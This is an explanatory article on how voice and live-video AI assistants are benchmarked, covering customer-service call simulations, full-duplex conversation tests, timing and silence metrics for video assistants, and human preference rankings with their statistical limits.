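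| GPT-Live-1 with Sol, low | 89.0% | 97.3% | 59.3% |
| GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra, medium | 90.1% | 94.9% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 91.7% | 96.1% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, high | 97.7% | 91.9% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 4 Live, high | 98.3% | 94.5% | 75.0% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 98.5% | 97.0% | 71.6% |
| Phonic 1.1, high | 99.5% | – | 82.8% |

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra ranked first on "Tau3", or τ³-Bench, the set of tests that includes τ-Voice. Less than three months later, Gemini 4 Live and two versions of Phonic were ahead of it. Gemini's lead was half a point, which is far too small to be meaningful with at most a few hundred tasks.

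Scores for old and new models in this table may not be comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes a version 2.0 of τ-Voice, with 50 tasks per industry and GPT-5.5 as the caller, and states that its scores are not comparable with those of version 1.0. GPT-Realtime-1.5 and some other older models still have exactly the scores they had under version 1.0, so the table may mix the two versions. GPT-Live-1 is also tested differently, with a caller that composes lines in real time and extra instructions for its voice model to hand reasoning and tool use to the second model.

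### What the shared tasks make visible

Gemini 3.8 Live answers 91.7% of the spoken puzzles and handles 96.1% of the conversation items correctly, but it completes only 30.1% of the customer-service tasks. The first two scores are therefore a poor guide to how well it would work as a phone agent. The Extended Thinking version completes 68.6% of the customer-service tasks, although its conversation score is about four points lower.

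This is partly because a customer-service task is a chain of steps. The assistant has to hear the name, find the account, follow the policy, make each change and keep track of what remains. If a task has $k$ steps and the assistant gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability $p^k$. With ten steps, raising $p$ from 90% to 95% raises the completion rate from 35% to 60%. Real steps aren't independent, but a test of isolated skills will still tend to understate how much a small improvement helps over a whole call.

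Using the same tasks as a text benchmark gives voice scores a point of reference. If a voice benchmark had its own questions, a score of 38% could mean either that the voice model was poor or that the questions were hard. Sierra kept the tasks, tools, policies and scoring program identical, so GPT-5's 85% in text shows that most of the tasks are solvable. A text test alone would have shown none of the voice models' progress, because text models could already do the tasks.

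However, Sierra's 85% reference point is becoming outdated because it comes from models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-Live-1 can now draw on GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any of them. To measure the current gap, a tester would have to run GPT-6 Astra on the same tasks in text.

The two GPT-Live-1 rows nearly separate the effect of the voice model from that of the model behind it. Both rows use the same voice model, but the task score rises from 59.3% to 74.5% when Astra at medium effort replaces Sol at low effort, while the conversation score falls slightly. So about 15 points of the task score depend on the second model and its effort setting. GPT-Live-1 leads GPT-Realtime-2.1 on the task score by about 14 points with Sol and about 29 with Astra.

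The conversation column is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim of a 30-point gain over GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench. On Artificial Analysis's subset, GPT-Live-1 with Astra scores 0.8 points lower than the older model, and GPT-Live-1 with Sol scores 1.6 points higher. Both models score so close to 100% on the subset that a large gain would be impossible. The two companies probably chose different items or settings.

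Customer-service scores could soon reach the same limit. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, added harder banking tasks that require the assistant to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. The best text model at the time completed about 25% of them, and only 40% when it was given exactly the documents it needed. The release also corrected errors in the older airline, shop and phone-company tasks, some of which had listed the wrong expected actions, so an assistant could fail them despite acting correctly.

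### A talking examiner and recorded people

τ-Voice uses GPT-4.1, a text model, as its caller and converts its lines into speech. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a voice model, GPT-Realtime, which talks to the assistant in real time and works through a list of goals. When booking a restaurant, for example, the caller asks for a table, gives the size of the party, leaves a phone number and asks for confirmation. If the assistant fails to deal with a goal, the caller repeats or rephrases it before moving on. There is no database to check, so a Gemini model grades the conversation from 1 to 5.

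The fast examiner may interrupt as soon as it has what it needs, while the slow one waits for the assistant to finish. Switching from the fast examiner to the slow one raised Moshi's score for tracking which thing the user meant from 2.76 to 3.84, and Freeze-Omni's score for handling corrections from 2.74 to 3.50. GPT-Realtime's scores on both fell slightly but were still the highest. An assistant's result therefore depends on how its caller behaves, and the effect differs between assistants.

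All three systems also did worse as conversations went on, which a test of single replies would miss. The grades are imprecise. On 120 conversations, their correlation with human grades ranged from 0.59 to 0.69, depending on the ability being graded. They are good enough to separate GPT-Realtime from Moshi, but a difference of a tenth of a point means little.

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* uses recordings of real speech, so the caller cannot react to the assistant. Twelve people recorded 100 requests on everyday microphones, with natural hesitations, false starts and corrections. The assistant has to call the right tools, such as a flight search, with the right details. GPT-Realtime-1.5 succeeded on 60% of the recordings, Gemini Live 3.1 on 54%, and a cascade of Whisper, GPT-4o and a speech synthesiser on 45%.

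The systems differed most when callers corrected themselves. In one recording, a traveller asks about Rome on June 1, then changes this to Milan on June 3 before finishing. Gemini Live 3.1 searched for flights to Rome 2.27 seconds before the traveller stopped speaking. The cascade also searched for Rome, because Whisper had finalised the transcript before the correction arrived. Only GPT-Realtime-1.5 got both the city and the date right. Across all recordings with a correction, GPT-Realtime-1.5 succeeded on 59% and the cascade on 18%. Gemini Live 3.1 was the fastest system in the test, and starting early saves time when users don't change their request, but it also makes the system act on plans that the user has already dropped.

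Gemini Live 3.1 gave no spoken reply to 22 of the 100 requests. It had called tools in 86% of those cases, so checking only the tool calls would have missed the silence.

The human recordings also help to settle which company's model interrupted least in τ-Voice. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* tested much the same three models and found that OpenAI's interrupted in 13.5% of cases, Google's Gemini Live 2.5 in 14.1% and xAI's in 25.5%. The order is the same as in the τ-Voice tables, though xAI's model did much worse with the simulated caller. This agreement is modest evidence that the simulated caller is realistic enough to rank models by how often they interrupt.

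### How far the simulated caller resembles a person

The simulated caller made the first serious mistake in 14 of the 91 failed calls, for instance by giving wrong information or hanging up before the assistant had finished the job. Such mistakes make voice models look worse than they are. Ray and colleagues report that the assistant was to blame in 79% of the failed clean calls they reviewed and 90% of the failed realistic ones. That supports their view that the scores mostly reflect the assistants, but one clean failure in five is still a large share to attribute to the test setup. Under version 2.0, Artificial Analysis discards a call in which the caller contradicts its instructions and runs it again, up to three times.

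Other features of the simulated caller probably make scores too high. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that it is more patient than real people and has a perfect memory. It does hang up if the assistant stays silent after two reminders. It is also instructed to spell names and numbers one character at a time, with pauses between them, which few annoyed customers would do as clearly. The assistant's tools also respond instantly, while a real company's database may be slow.

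The caller in τ-Voice reads a transcript of the assistant's speech instead of hearing it, so an assistant could mumble a confirmation number without lowering its score. The researchers respond that the reviewers could understand the assistant in all 91 calls. This is reassuring about those three models, but the reviewers were listening carefully to recordings, and a customer on a busy street might understand less. Sierra notes that newer models with more expressive voices would need to be checked again.

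All the calls are in English, and a synthesiser produces the accents from written descriptions. A synthetic Bengali accent may be easier or harder for a model than the speech of people from Dhaka, so Ray and colleagues call the accent results indicative, not definitive. An 18-point loss for xAI's model is still a strong reason to test it with real speakers. Version 2.0 may provide less evidence about accents, because its caller has two voices, down from seven in version 1.0. Other testers have started to look beyond English, including ServiceNow in *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual* (Bogavelli, 2026).

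Pausing the simulation while the simulated caller computes its reply could also change how an assistant behaves. The researchers tested this by adding artificial delays of five seconds and saw no ill effects. They report that 95% of the caller's actual delays were under about 1.5 seconds. The test covered models that track time by the audio they receive. A delegating assistant is a harder case because its second model can keep working during the pause, which may be why GPT-Live-1 is tested with a caller that runs in real time. Even with a real-time caller, the measured delays depend on which clock the tester uses.

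OpenAI's models also play both caller and assistant in some of these tests. GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.5 plays the caller in τ-Voice. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2*, GPT-Realtime plays the examiner, and conversations scored highest when the assistant was also GPT-Realtime. An assistant might find it easier to follow a caller from the same company with similar training. Nobody has shown that this happens, and xAI's model did slightly better overall than OpenAI's in the March 2026 results. Lin and colleagues chose GPT-Realtime as the examiner because it was stable and rarely forgot its role. Their software accepts other examiners, so they could rerun the test with a different company's model and see whether the ranking changes.

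Statistics on individual tasks suggest that the benchmark at least measures something consistent. Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau-Voice* collects 8,382 results from six systems and fits a model in which the probability of success is

$$p = \sigma(\theta - z + c),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the system's ability, $z$ for the task's difficulty, $c$ for an adjustment that appears to reflect the test condition, and $\sigma$ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. The lab fitted the model to 80% of the results and tested it on the rest. Given one success and one failure from the held-out results, the model assigned the higher probability to the success about 85% of the time. So hard tasks tend to be hard for every system, and a single ability score captures much of the pattern. A test with an unrealistic caller could be just as consistent, though.

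The most direct check is to have people make the calls. Artificial Analysis does this for a separate set of much easier tasks, such as booking a dental check-up. The August 2025 version of GPT Realtime completed 90.0% of these tasks and GPT-Live-1 with Astra completed 88.3%, so the large gain on the simulated calls disappears. A model that already completes 90% of the tasks has little room to improve, so the difference between the human and simulated results could come from the tasks, the callers or both. Separating the two would require people to make the same calls as the simulated customer. Ray and colleagues plan to do human studies.

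## Tests on live video: when to speak and when to stay silent

An assistant on a phone call can use the caller's speech to decide when to reply, but one that watches live video may have to speak when nobody has said anything for minutes. Suppose a cook points a phone camera at a pan and says, "Tell me when the water boils." The assistant has to stay quiet while the water simmers, speak soon after it boils, and then not repeat itself while the water keeps boiling.

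A tester could show the assistant a picture of the pan and ask whether the water is boiling. That would test whether the assistant recognises boiling water, but not whether it can decide when to speak, because the question prompts it to answer. Many video tests have the same limitation. The test program pauses the video, asks a question, grades the answer and resumes the video. *Don't Pause! Every prediction matters in a streaming video* (2026) calls this procedure "pause-ask-play". An assistant with full marks on such a test might still make needless comments, or stay silent while the pan boils dry.

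### InteractionBench (video)

*InteractionBench* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system speaks in time and otherwise keeps quiet. The benchmark, InteractionBench (video), has 1,060 interactions on 812 videos, which last 159 seconds on average. Some interactions involve questions about what is in view now or was in view earlier. About 70% require the system to wait for something or to keep giving updates, for example by reporting each green light or counting the eggs that go into a bowl.

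In 69 interactions, the requested event never happens, so any reply is a false alarm. Another 53 are counting tasks with near misses, moments that look like the counted event but don't complete it.

For each event, annotators marked the earliest moment at which the video so far contains enough evidence for a reply. A response window opens one second before that moment and closes when the next event's window opens. The first thing the system says in the window counts as its reply to the event, and $d_n$ is the number of seconds by which the reply to event $n$ is late. Anything else the system says is a violation, whether it comes before the first window or repeats an earlier report. With $N$ events and $V$ violations, timing accuracy and silence compliance are

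$$TA = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{d_n}{5}\right), \qquad SC = 100\,\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{V}{N}\right).$$

An event with no reply adds nothing to timing accuracy. For most tasks, the overall score combines these two with content accuracy $A$, which measures whether the replies are correct:

$$\text{Overall} = \frac{1}{2}\left(A + \frac{2\,TA\cdot SC}{TA+SC}\right).$$

The fraction on the right is the harmonic mean, which is low whenever either timing or silence is low. A script that always speaks gets 98.8 for timing but 0 overall. A script that never speaks gets 6.5 overall, all from the 69 videos in which silence is correct.

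Suppose the events happen at 10 and 30 seconds. The assistant reports them correctly at 11 and 34 seconds, and makes one needless remark at 20 seconds. The first reply is one second late and scores 0.8, and the second is four seconds late and scores 0.2, so timing accuracy is 50. The needless remark counts as one violation for two events, so silence compliance is 50. Both replies are correct, so $A$ is 100 and the overall score is 75.

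A second needless remark would reduce silence compliance to 0 and the overall score to 50. A hundred more would not lower either score, because silence compliance can't go below zero. This matters because most polled models, which a program asks every second whether to speak, have zero silence compliance on at least 72% of the items that contain an event. When Song and colleagues tried a smoother formula, in which the score keeps falling with each extra remark, JoyAI-VL rose from eighth to third place out of 20.

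If the needless remark came at 29.5 seconds instead of 20, it would fall in the second event's window and count as the reply to that event, regardless of its content. Timing accuracy would rise to 90, and the correct report at 34 seconds would become the violation. Content accuracy would drop to 50, so the overall score would still fall, to about 57. The researchers ignore content when they match replies to events because otherwise a system could list guesses until one fitted. Timing accuracy alone therefore doesn't measure how many events a system reported correctly. When the researchers gave timing credit only for correct replies, the score of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, fell from 75.6 to 50.6.

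### Timely speech costs silence

Qwen3-VL-8B is an open model that answers one prompt at a time, so the test program polls it. JoyAI-VL and AsynKV decide for themselves when to speak. The last system in the table is an agent in which Claude Sonnet 5 can use tools to inspect the video before each decision.

| System | Content | Timing | Silence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, polled | 54.2 | 77.8 | 10.9 | 34.8 |
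| JoyAI-VL | 45.7 | 66.8 | 29.2 | 33.8 |
| AsynKV | 25.6 | 19.6 | 78.0 | 27.6 |
| Human volunteers | 51.3 | 63.5 | 74.7 | 53.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, polled | 66.0 | 82.9 | 17.6 | 44.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, agent | 66.7 | 70.7 | 55.5 | 61.2 |

Both Claude rows come from a smaller set of items. The systems that reply on time mostly do so by speaking very often. In one video, the user asks to be told whenever the traffic light turns green, which happens four times. Qwen3-VL-8B spoke 104 times. Four of these replies counted as reports of the green lights, five came too early and 95 were repeats. JoyAI-VL spoke three times and missed three of the four lights. Across the whole benchmark, AsynKV spoke too little. It raised no false alarms in the 69 videos without an event, but it also said nothing in 159 of the 160 counting tasks.

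Talking less helps only if the system drops the replies it shouldn't give. When the researchers deleted replies at random, silence compliance rose but timing accuracy fell. When they used the answer key to delete only the violations, Qwen3-VL-8B's overall score on the smaller set rose from 33.9 to 66.2, and its timing didn't change. The model was already giving useful replies, but among thousands of useless ones. A real system has no answer key, but the experiment shows how much of the low score comes from choosing the wrong replies to give.

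The near misses test whether a system can tell an event from something similar. To pass one of these 53 tasks, a system must earn some timing credit for the real events and stay silent within five seconds of a near miss. JoyAI-VL passed 22.6%, the same share as a script that speaks in bursts without seeing anything. The best open model passed 26.4%. JoyAI-VL also spoke in 62 of the 69 videos where nothing needed reporting.

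A script can do well on timing tests because some items can be solved without seeing the video. If events tend to come late in a clip, for example, a system can score well just by waiting. *Speak When You See It* (2026) therefore compares the published results of proactive assistants, which speak without a fresh question, with policies that never see the video. Song and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-8B without any frames, and it scored 15.7, compared with 34.8 with the video, so the video contributed about 19 points.

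The agent's overall score of 61.2 is above the volunteers' 53.6, but no user could get that performance live, because the test pauses the video while the agent takes a median of 37 seconds over each decision. When those delays are counted, the agent's timing accuracy falls from 70.7 to 0.3 and its overall score falls to 28.5. Polled Claude Sonnet 5 takes 2.4 seconds per decision, and counting that delay lowers its timing accuracy from 82.9 to 45.5. No system that keeps up with the video scores above 40 on both timing and silence.

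### Offline scores and live behaviour

Giving a model the finished video and asking when it would have spoken and what it would have said would take far fewer resources than testing it live. Song and colleagues compared this offline method with live runs on the same items, using eight configurations. The correlation between offline and live scores was 0.18 for content, 0.06 for timing and −0.08 for silence.

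With only eight configurations, a measured correlation of 0.06 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7, so it doesn't establish that the true correlation is near zero. The individual answers are better evidence. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 65.0% of the 688 multiple-choice items correctly live, 35.6% offline, and 22.4% both ways. The expected overlap would be about 23% if the two results were unrelated. Rankings of the six open models also changed. Qwen3-VL-4B had the highest offline accuracy but came fifth in the live test, while Gemma-3n had the lowest offline accuracy and the best live timing.

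Some of this mismatch comes from the offline task itself. Declining to answer offline counts as an error, and finding the right second in a finished video is a different skill from noticing an event as it happens. Recognition may therefore still matter to live performance, but a developer can't use this kind of offline score to choose a live assistant.

*OmniPro* (2026) found a similar split with a different method. In one mode, the tester asks the model about an event shortly before and shortly after it happens. In the other, the model runs freely and chooses when to speak. MiniCPM-o 4.5 averaged 25.8 when asked and 20.9 when running freely. Its score for event alerts was 18.2 when asked and 44.2 when running freely, while its score for narration went from 45.9 to 6.9. The modes use different metrics, and narration is multiple choice only in the first, so the size of these changes means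 little, but the model's strengths still differ greatly between modes in ways the averages don't show.

Letting a model run freely also reveals failures that build up over time. MiniCPM-o 4.5 scored 29.1 on events in the first minute of a video and 0.3 on events after the third minute. *StreamVibe* (2026) likewise tests models both at separate moments and over a whole video, where each decision depends on what the model has already said.

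Early tests often avoided the free-running mode for practical reasons. According to *Em-Garde* (2026), OVO-Bench, a test of live video understanding, used an indirect offline measure because few models at the time could decide when to speak.

### Video calls

A camera can also help an assistant judge whether someone has finished speaking. If a speaker says "What do you think..." and looks away for a second and a half, a person on a video call can see that the speaker is still thinking, but from the sound alone the speaker might seem to have finished.

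In *VideoFDB*, Mazumdar, Park and colleagues built a test from 237 clips of real video calls. The clips cover 11 kinds of behaviour, including laughter, thinking pauses with averted eyes, and interruptions by gesture. The researchers streamed one person's side of the call to the assistant, which took the other person's place. The model GPT-4o then rated the assistant's replies from 0 to 5 on three measures: how natural the conversation was, how well the assistant timed its speech around the visual cue, and how well its words fitted the cue's meaning.

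The researchers ran seven models twice, once with sound and video and once with sound alone. Each cell in the table gives the score with video, then the score with sound alone.

| System | Fluency | Timing around cues | Fit with meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Native | 3.33 / 3.35 | 2.81 / 2.98 | 3.37 / 3.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 3.15 / 3.40 | 2.20 / 2.64 | 3.16 / 3.03 |
| GPT Realtime | 2.72 / 2.93 | 2.50 / 2.37 | 3.02 / 3.59 |
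| GPT Realtime mini | 2.91 / 3.05 | 2.37 / 2.48 | 2.90 / 3.12 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 3.03 / 3.45 | 3.54 / 3.76 | 3.63 / 3.10 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 0.65 / 1.48 | 1.37 / 1.70 | 1.54 / 2.15 |
| VITA-1.5 | 1.19 / 1.62 | 1.57 / 1.37 | 2.53 / 3.02 |
| Person in the original call | 4.16 | 4.20 | 4.24 |

Fluency, one of the three measures, was lower with video for all seven models. But the version with video did better in five of the 21 comparisons, including a half-point gain for MiniCPM-o 4.5 on fit with meaning, and Gemini 2.5's average was the same with and without video. Mazumdar and colleagues write that the versions with video did worse in every case, which these results don't quite support.

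One of the two failures the researchers name is "captioning collapse", in which the model describes what it sees instead of taking part in the conversation. Mini-Omni2 did this in about nine out of ten replies with video but returned to ordinary dialogue when it had only audio. GPT Realtime had a milder form and sometimes opened with "I can see you're..." before getting to the point. A picture-description test would reward this habit.

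In the other failure, "visual-stream ignorance", the video makes almost no difference. GPT Realtime mini's replies with and without video were paraphrases of each other, and the video rarely affected the timing of its speech. A user might reasonably assume that it was using the video, since the camera was on and the replies made sense.

Most of the models received one frame per second, which is too slow to capture a nod or a glance. But sending more frames didn't solve the problem for MiniCPM-o 4.5, the only model whose frame rate the researchers could change. It did best at two frames per second. At ten frames per second, its fluency had fallen from 3.55 to 2.33 and its speech was becoming incoherent.

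Many differences between the two versions are small compared with the uncertainty, which is often about half a point in either direction. The judge also works from transcripts and written captions, so it can miss whatever the captions leave out. Three judge models agreed to within one point on 77–89% of ratings, but nearly every gap between a model's two versions is smaller than one point. The scores are good evidence that video brings no large, general benefit to these models, but much weaker evidence that it does harm, apart from the consistent drop in fluency.

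### Everyday assistance

*Omni-Life* (Hong, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants on tasks such as watching for a fall, reporting when a lift opens or counting cups of coffee. Of the 400 videos, 290 require at least one intervention and 110 require silence throughout. The videos contain 555 moments when the assistant should speak, each with a fixed time window. A video generator produced 277 of the videos, which let the researchers include dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk.

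An assistant handles a video correctly only if it says the right thing in every window and stays silent the rest of the time. MOSS-VL, the best of the 12 configurations, did this in 13 of the 290 videos (4.48%), and Gemini 3.8 Live did it in 11. Four people who took the same test averaged 53.10%. No configuration correctly handled any video that required more than one intervention.

As on InteractionBench (video), the systems either speak when they should stay silent or stay silent when they should speak. Recall here is the share of the 555 moments that got a correct and timely reply. JoyAI-VL had the highest recall, at 20.00%, but it also spoke in all 110 videos that required silence. At another 74.6% of the moments, it spoke on time but said something wrong. Gander stayed silent in 99.09% of the videos that required silence, but its recall was 1.08%. Gemini 3.8 Live said nothing in 230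 of the 290 videos where help was needed.

Gemini's result is the clearest example of multiple-choice scores failing to predict live behaviour. It correctly answered 78.25% of multiple-choice questions about what an assistant should say in these videos. When it had to speak unprompted, its recall was 3.42%, meaning it offered almost none of the help that was needed.

Slow replies don't explain these results. Hong and colleagues rescored the recordings with every deadline extended by ten seconds, and no system gained more than 5.95 points. Prompt replies can also be harmful. In a synthetic video of a man who has fallen in a bathroom, MiniCPM-o 4.5 responded on time and recognised the fall, but advised cleaning up the water and helping him up. The reference answer was to avoid moving hastily and call for emergency help.

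In tasks for people with impaired vision, JoyAI-VL handled 6 of 46 moments correctly. A blind person using a phone could move the camera or ask again, which a recorded video doesn't allow, so the figure doesn't show how often such an assistant would help in live use.

### Disputed reference times

All of these scores depend on someone deciding when a reply was due. Water doesn't start boiling at a precise second, so one careful annotator might choose the first large bubbles and another a rolling boil.

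For InteractionBench (video), Song and colleagues tested how much the exact event times matter by moving every event one second earlier or later. The ranking of 30 configurations hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.917, but some individual scores were sensitive to the shift. One agent, which had seen the whole video, placed its replies very close to the marked times. Moving every event one second later made many of those replies premature and lowered the agent's overall score by 14.2 points. A one-second disagreement between annotators can therefore lower a precise system's score far more than that of a talkative system, whose silence score is already near zero.

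The penalty for lateness is also a choice. Cui, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention*, introduce P3IBench, which has 533 tasks involving household events, road accidents, crimes, and mistakes in jobs such as packing. A correct reply at time $t$ to an event at time $\tau$ earns

$$e^{-0.05\,|t-\tau|},$$

and the benchmark then divides the best reply's credit by the number of replies matched to that event. A single correct reply that is four seconds late earns 0.82 here, but only 0.2 in the timing score of InteractionBench (video).

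P3IBench reports two versions of each score. In the one-way version, a reply before the first event earns nothing. The two-way version matches each reply to the nearest event, so an early reply can earn credit. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 29.21 for accident warnings in the one-way version and 68.83 in the two-way version.

The choice of rule can reverse a conclusion about progress. Cui and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, extra training on examples of when to speak. After the first stage, its accident-warning score fell from 30.93 to 2.96 under the one-way rule but rose from 41.78 to 61.78 under the two-way rule. The training evidently made it warn earlier. A driver would usually prefer an early warning to a late one, which favours the two-way rule, but only if the assistant doesn't also warn about ordinary traffic. The accident task probably can't test for such false warnings. A model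 that never spoke scored 0 on that task and 26 on a task about disappearing objects, which suggests only the object task includes videos where silence is correct.

GPT-5.6-Luna had the best overall score on P3IBench under both rules, with 46.59 under the two-way rule and 38.78 under the one-way rule. The dispute over the rules therefore affects how good the model appears to be more than whether it ranks first.

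### People as the standard

The volunteers' score of 53.6 on InteractionBench (video) is not a ceiling, and Song and colleagues don't present it as one. The volunteers watched in a browser and pressed a key when they were ready to reply. Unlike someone watching a real pan, they could type while the video was paused and rewatch anything that had already played.

The scoring also lowered the volunteers' results. In 13.9% of their replies to event alerts, they typed only "now", which earns timing credit but no content credit, even though it is a good answer to "Tell me when the water boils." Alerts make up about 30% of the items and content is half of the score, so accepting these replies would add roughly two points overall. It would still leave most of the gap in content accuracy on alerts, where the volunteers scored 19.5% and polled Qwen3-VL-8B scored 78.7%. Some of that gap may exist because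 models could answer many items with an option letter, while a model judge had to decide whether a volunteer's typed words matched the right option. These scores do not show that the model understood the events better.

The volunteers' timing accuracy was also lower than Qwen3-VL-8B's, at 63.5 against 77.8. The model was seldom late because it talked nearly every second, while the volunteers had to notice each event and then press the key. Unnecessary replies are a more useful comparison. The volunteers made 0.18 repeated and 0.09 premature replies per event, while Qwen3-VL-8B made 14.83 and 4.45, a gap too large for any plausible change to the reference times to close.

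Omni-Life's human baseline comes from only four people, who gave a correct and timely reply at 62.34% of the required moments. They could have missed the rest because their attention lapsed or because the time windows are too strict. But the models had the same windows, so strictness alone can't explain why people got 53.10% of the videos fully right and the best model got 4.48%.

### The model or the polling method

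Qwen3-VL-8B's 95 repetitions are partly a result of how the test is set up. In the standard setup, each poll is a fresh prompt without the model's earlier replies, so nothing in it shows that the model has already announced the green light. Song and colleagues reran six open models with their earlier frames and replies included. Silence compliance rose for all six, but the effect on the overall score varied.

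| Model | Fresh prompt each second | With earlier replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.8 | 32.9 |
| LLaVA-OV2 | 34.5 | 24.9 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
| Gemma-3n | 27.8 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 26.2 | 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 18.7 | 22.2 |

Qwen3-VL-8B is the best of the six with the first method and third with the second. MiniCPM-o 4.5's gain is partly due to a separate change in how the model selected words. Gemma-3n did worse when given a record of its replies, partly because it often stopped after its first answer. A ranking of polled models therefore depends on the particular polling program as well as the models.

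Omni-Life reports an even larger effect of this kind. Repeating the task to Gemini 3.8 Live every five seconds raised its recall from 3.42% to 20.54%, but also raised its unwanted replies from 0.57 to 5.16 per minute of required silence. The same reminders slightly lowered the recall of Qwen3.5 Flash. Gemini was nearly silent in the main test partly because the instruction was given only once, although a cook using the assistant would also expect to give it only once.

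Giving the instruction aloud instead of in writing also changed the results. Qwen3.5 Flash's unwanted replies in the first two seconds of the videos rose from 1 to 333. One of them was "Okay, I am watching", followed by a question about which basketball rule the user wanted to know. The benchmark counts this as breaking the silence, but many users would welcome a short confirmation that the assistant had heard them.

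A model can show opposite faults on two benchmarks. On InteractionBench (video), MMDuet2 made more than seven premature and seven repeated replies per event. On P3IBench, it gave no replies in the accident and object tasks. The benchmarks used different videos, instructions and frame rates, so it isn't clear which difference caused the silence. Cui and colleagues conclude that models trained to speak up on their own have become too quiet, and MMDuet2 fits that description. JoyAI-VL is a less convincing example. It gave no reply in 79% of the accident windows, but its accident score rose from 19.66 to 50.62 when early replies were allowed to count, so it had often replied before the window opened.

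JoyAI-VL comes with its own controller, which manages its memory and turns. When Song and colleagues kept the controller but replaced the model with Qwen3-VL-8B, silence compliance fell from 25.9 to 11.0. That is not far above the 5.9 that Qwen3-VL-8B scored on the same items under ordinary polling, which means most of JoyAI-VL's modest compliance came from the model rather than the controller. Few other comparisons change one part at a time, so for most published live-video scores we can't tell how much is due to the model and how much to the program that runs it.

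## Ratings by people, automatic judges and combined rankings

Every timed test needs a rule for when a reply is due, and researchers disagree about what that rule should be. They can instead ask people to talk to two assistants and say which they prefer. This comparison needs no time window or reference answer, and people's choices can reflect anything they noticed.

When it launched GPT-Live, OpenAI had raters compare it with Advanced Voice Mode in matched conversations of five to ten minutes, measuring overall preference, turn-taking, interruptions, flow and naturalness. Raters preferred GPT-Live-1 75.7% of the time and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini 69.2% of the time, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*.

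### Converting 75.7% into a rating

Public rankings usually express preferences as Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often each side wins. If people prefer system A to system B with probability $p$, the gap is

$$R_A - R_B = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For $p = 0.757$ the gap is about 197 points, and for the mini version's 0.692 it is about 141. With only two systems, the conversion adds no information. It also leaves out the strength of each preference, so a rater who found GPT-Live slightly nicer counts as much as one who strongly disliked the old version.

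The margin of error depends on the number of comparisons, $n$. A 95% interval for the preference is roughly $p \pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$.

| Comparisons | Preference for GPT-Live-1 | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% to 84% | 125 to 289 |
| 400 | 71% to 80% | 160 to 240 |
| 1,000 | 73% to 78% | 173 to 224 |

The text of OpenAI's announcement gives neither the number of comparisons nor a margin of error. Even 100 comparisons would be enough to show clearly that raters preferred GPT-Live-1, so the missing number matters more for judging the size of the gain. It would take about 360 comparisons of each model to be confident that the full version's lead over the mini version isn't due to chance, and more if the same few raters made many of the comparisons.

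A bigger limitation is that, as *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* points out, OpenAI compared GPT-Live only with its own predecessor. The 75.7% therefore doesn't measure how GPT-Live compares with rival assistants.

### What a preference mixes together

A rater may vote for an assistant because of its pleasant voice, quick reply, warm manner or correct answer, and it's impossible to tell which from the vote alone. Asking separate questions about turn-taking or flow helps only partly, since a rater who loves the voice may give the assistant higher scores on everything.

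Scale AI's *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) controls for some of these influences. It ranks models using people's everyday conversations on the company's chat platform. For fewer than 5% of spoken prompts, the platform gets replies from two models, and the user chooses between them or declares a tie. Users could recognise their usual model by its voice, so the platform gives that model a different voice. It also pairs only voices of the same gender, and holds back the faster reply until the slower one is ready. Delaying the faster reply makes the comparison of answers fairer, but it removes response latency from the ranking.

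Users tended to prefer longer replies. Grok Voice trailed GPT-4o Audio by 35 points, but by only 9 after the researchers adjusted for length and formatting. Users also said why they disliked the losing reply. GPT-Realtime-1.5 lost mostly because it misheard people, while Qwen 3 Omni lost mostly because of how it sounded. Poor content accounted for 23% of failures on the first turn and 43% from the eleventh turn on, which is a good reason to test with longer conversations like OpenAI's.

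*Voice Showdown* doesn't yet cover full-duplex conversation. Gosai and colleagues argue that interruptions and overlapping speech "cannot be reduced to side-by-side preference judgments" and call for a different way of ranking.

### An arena with live calls

Artificial Analysis ranks voice systems through live calls in its Speech Agent Arena. A paid participant receives a task, such as ordering two pizzas and a side for less than $45, and completes it in separate calls with two systems whose identities are hidden. The participant must then choose one. Each call can unfold differently, so speed and interruptions can affect the vote.

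The system people preferred most at the arena's launch in August 2026 was far from the best at completing tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) gives Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, at its minimal reasoning setting, a rating of 1,046 and a task success rate of 74.6%. Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 completed 94.7% of its tasks but was rated only 908. The 138-point gap means that people would choose the Gemini model over Grok about 69% of the time. Artificial Analysis notes that some calls sounded successful even though the final action had failed, as in the τ-Voice call where Mei Patel thanked Gemini Live for a change it hadn't made. Participants who don't know about such a failure can't take it into account when they choose between assistants.

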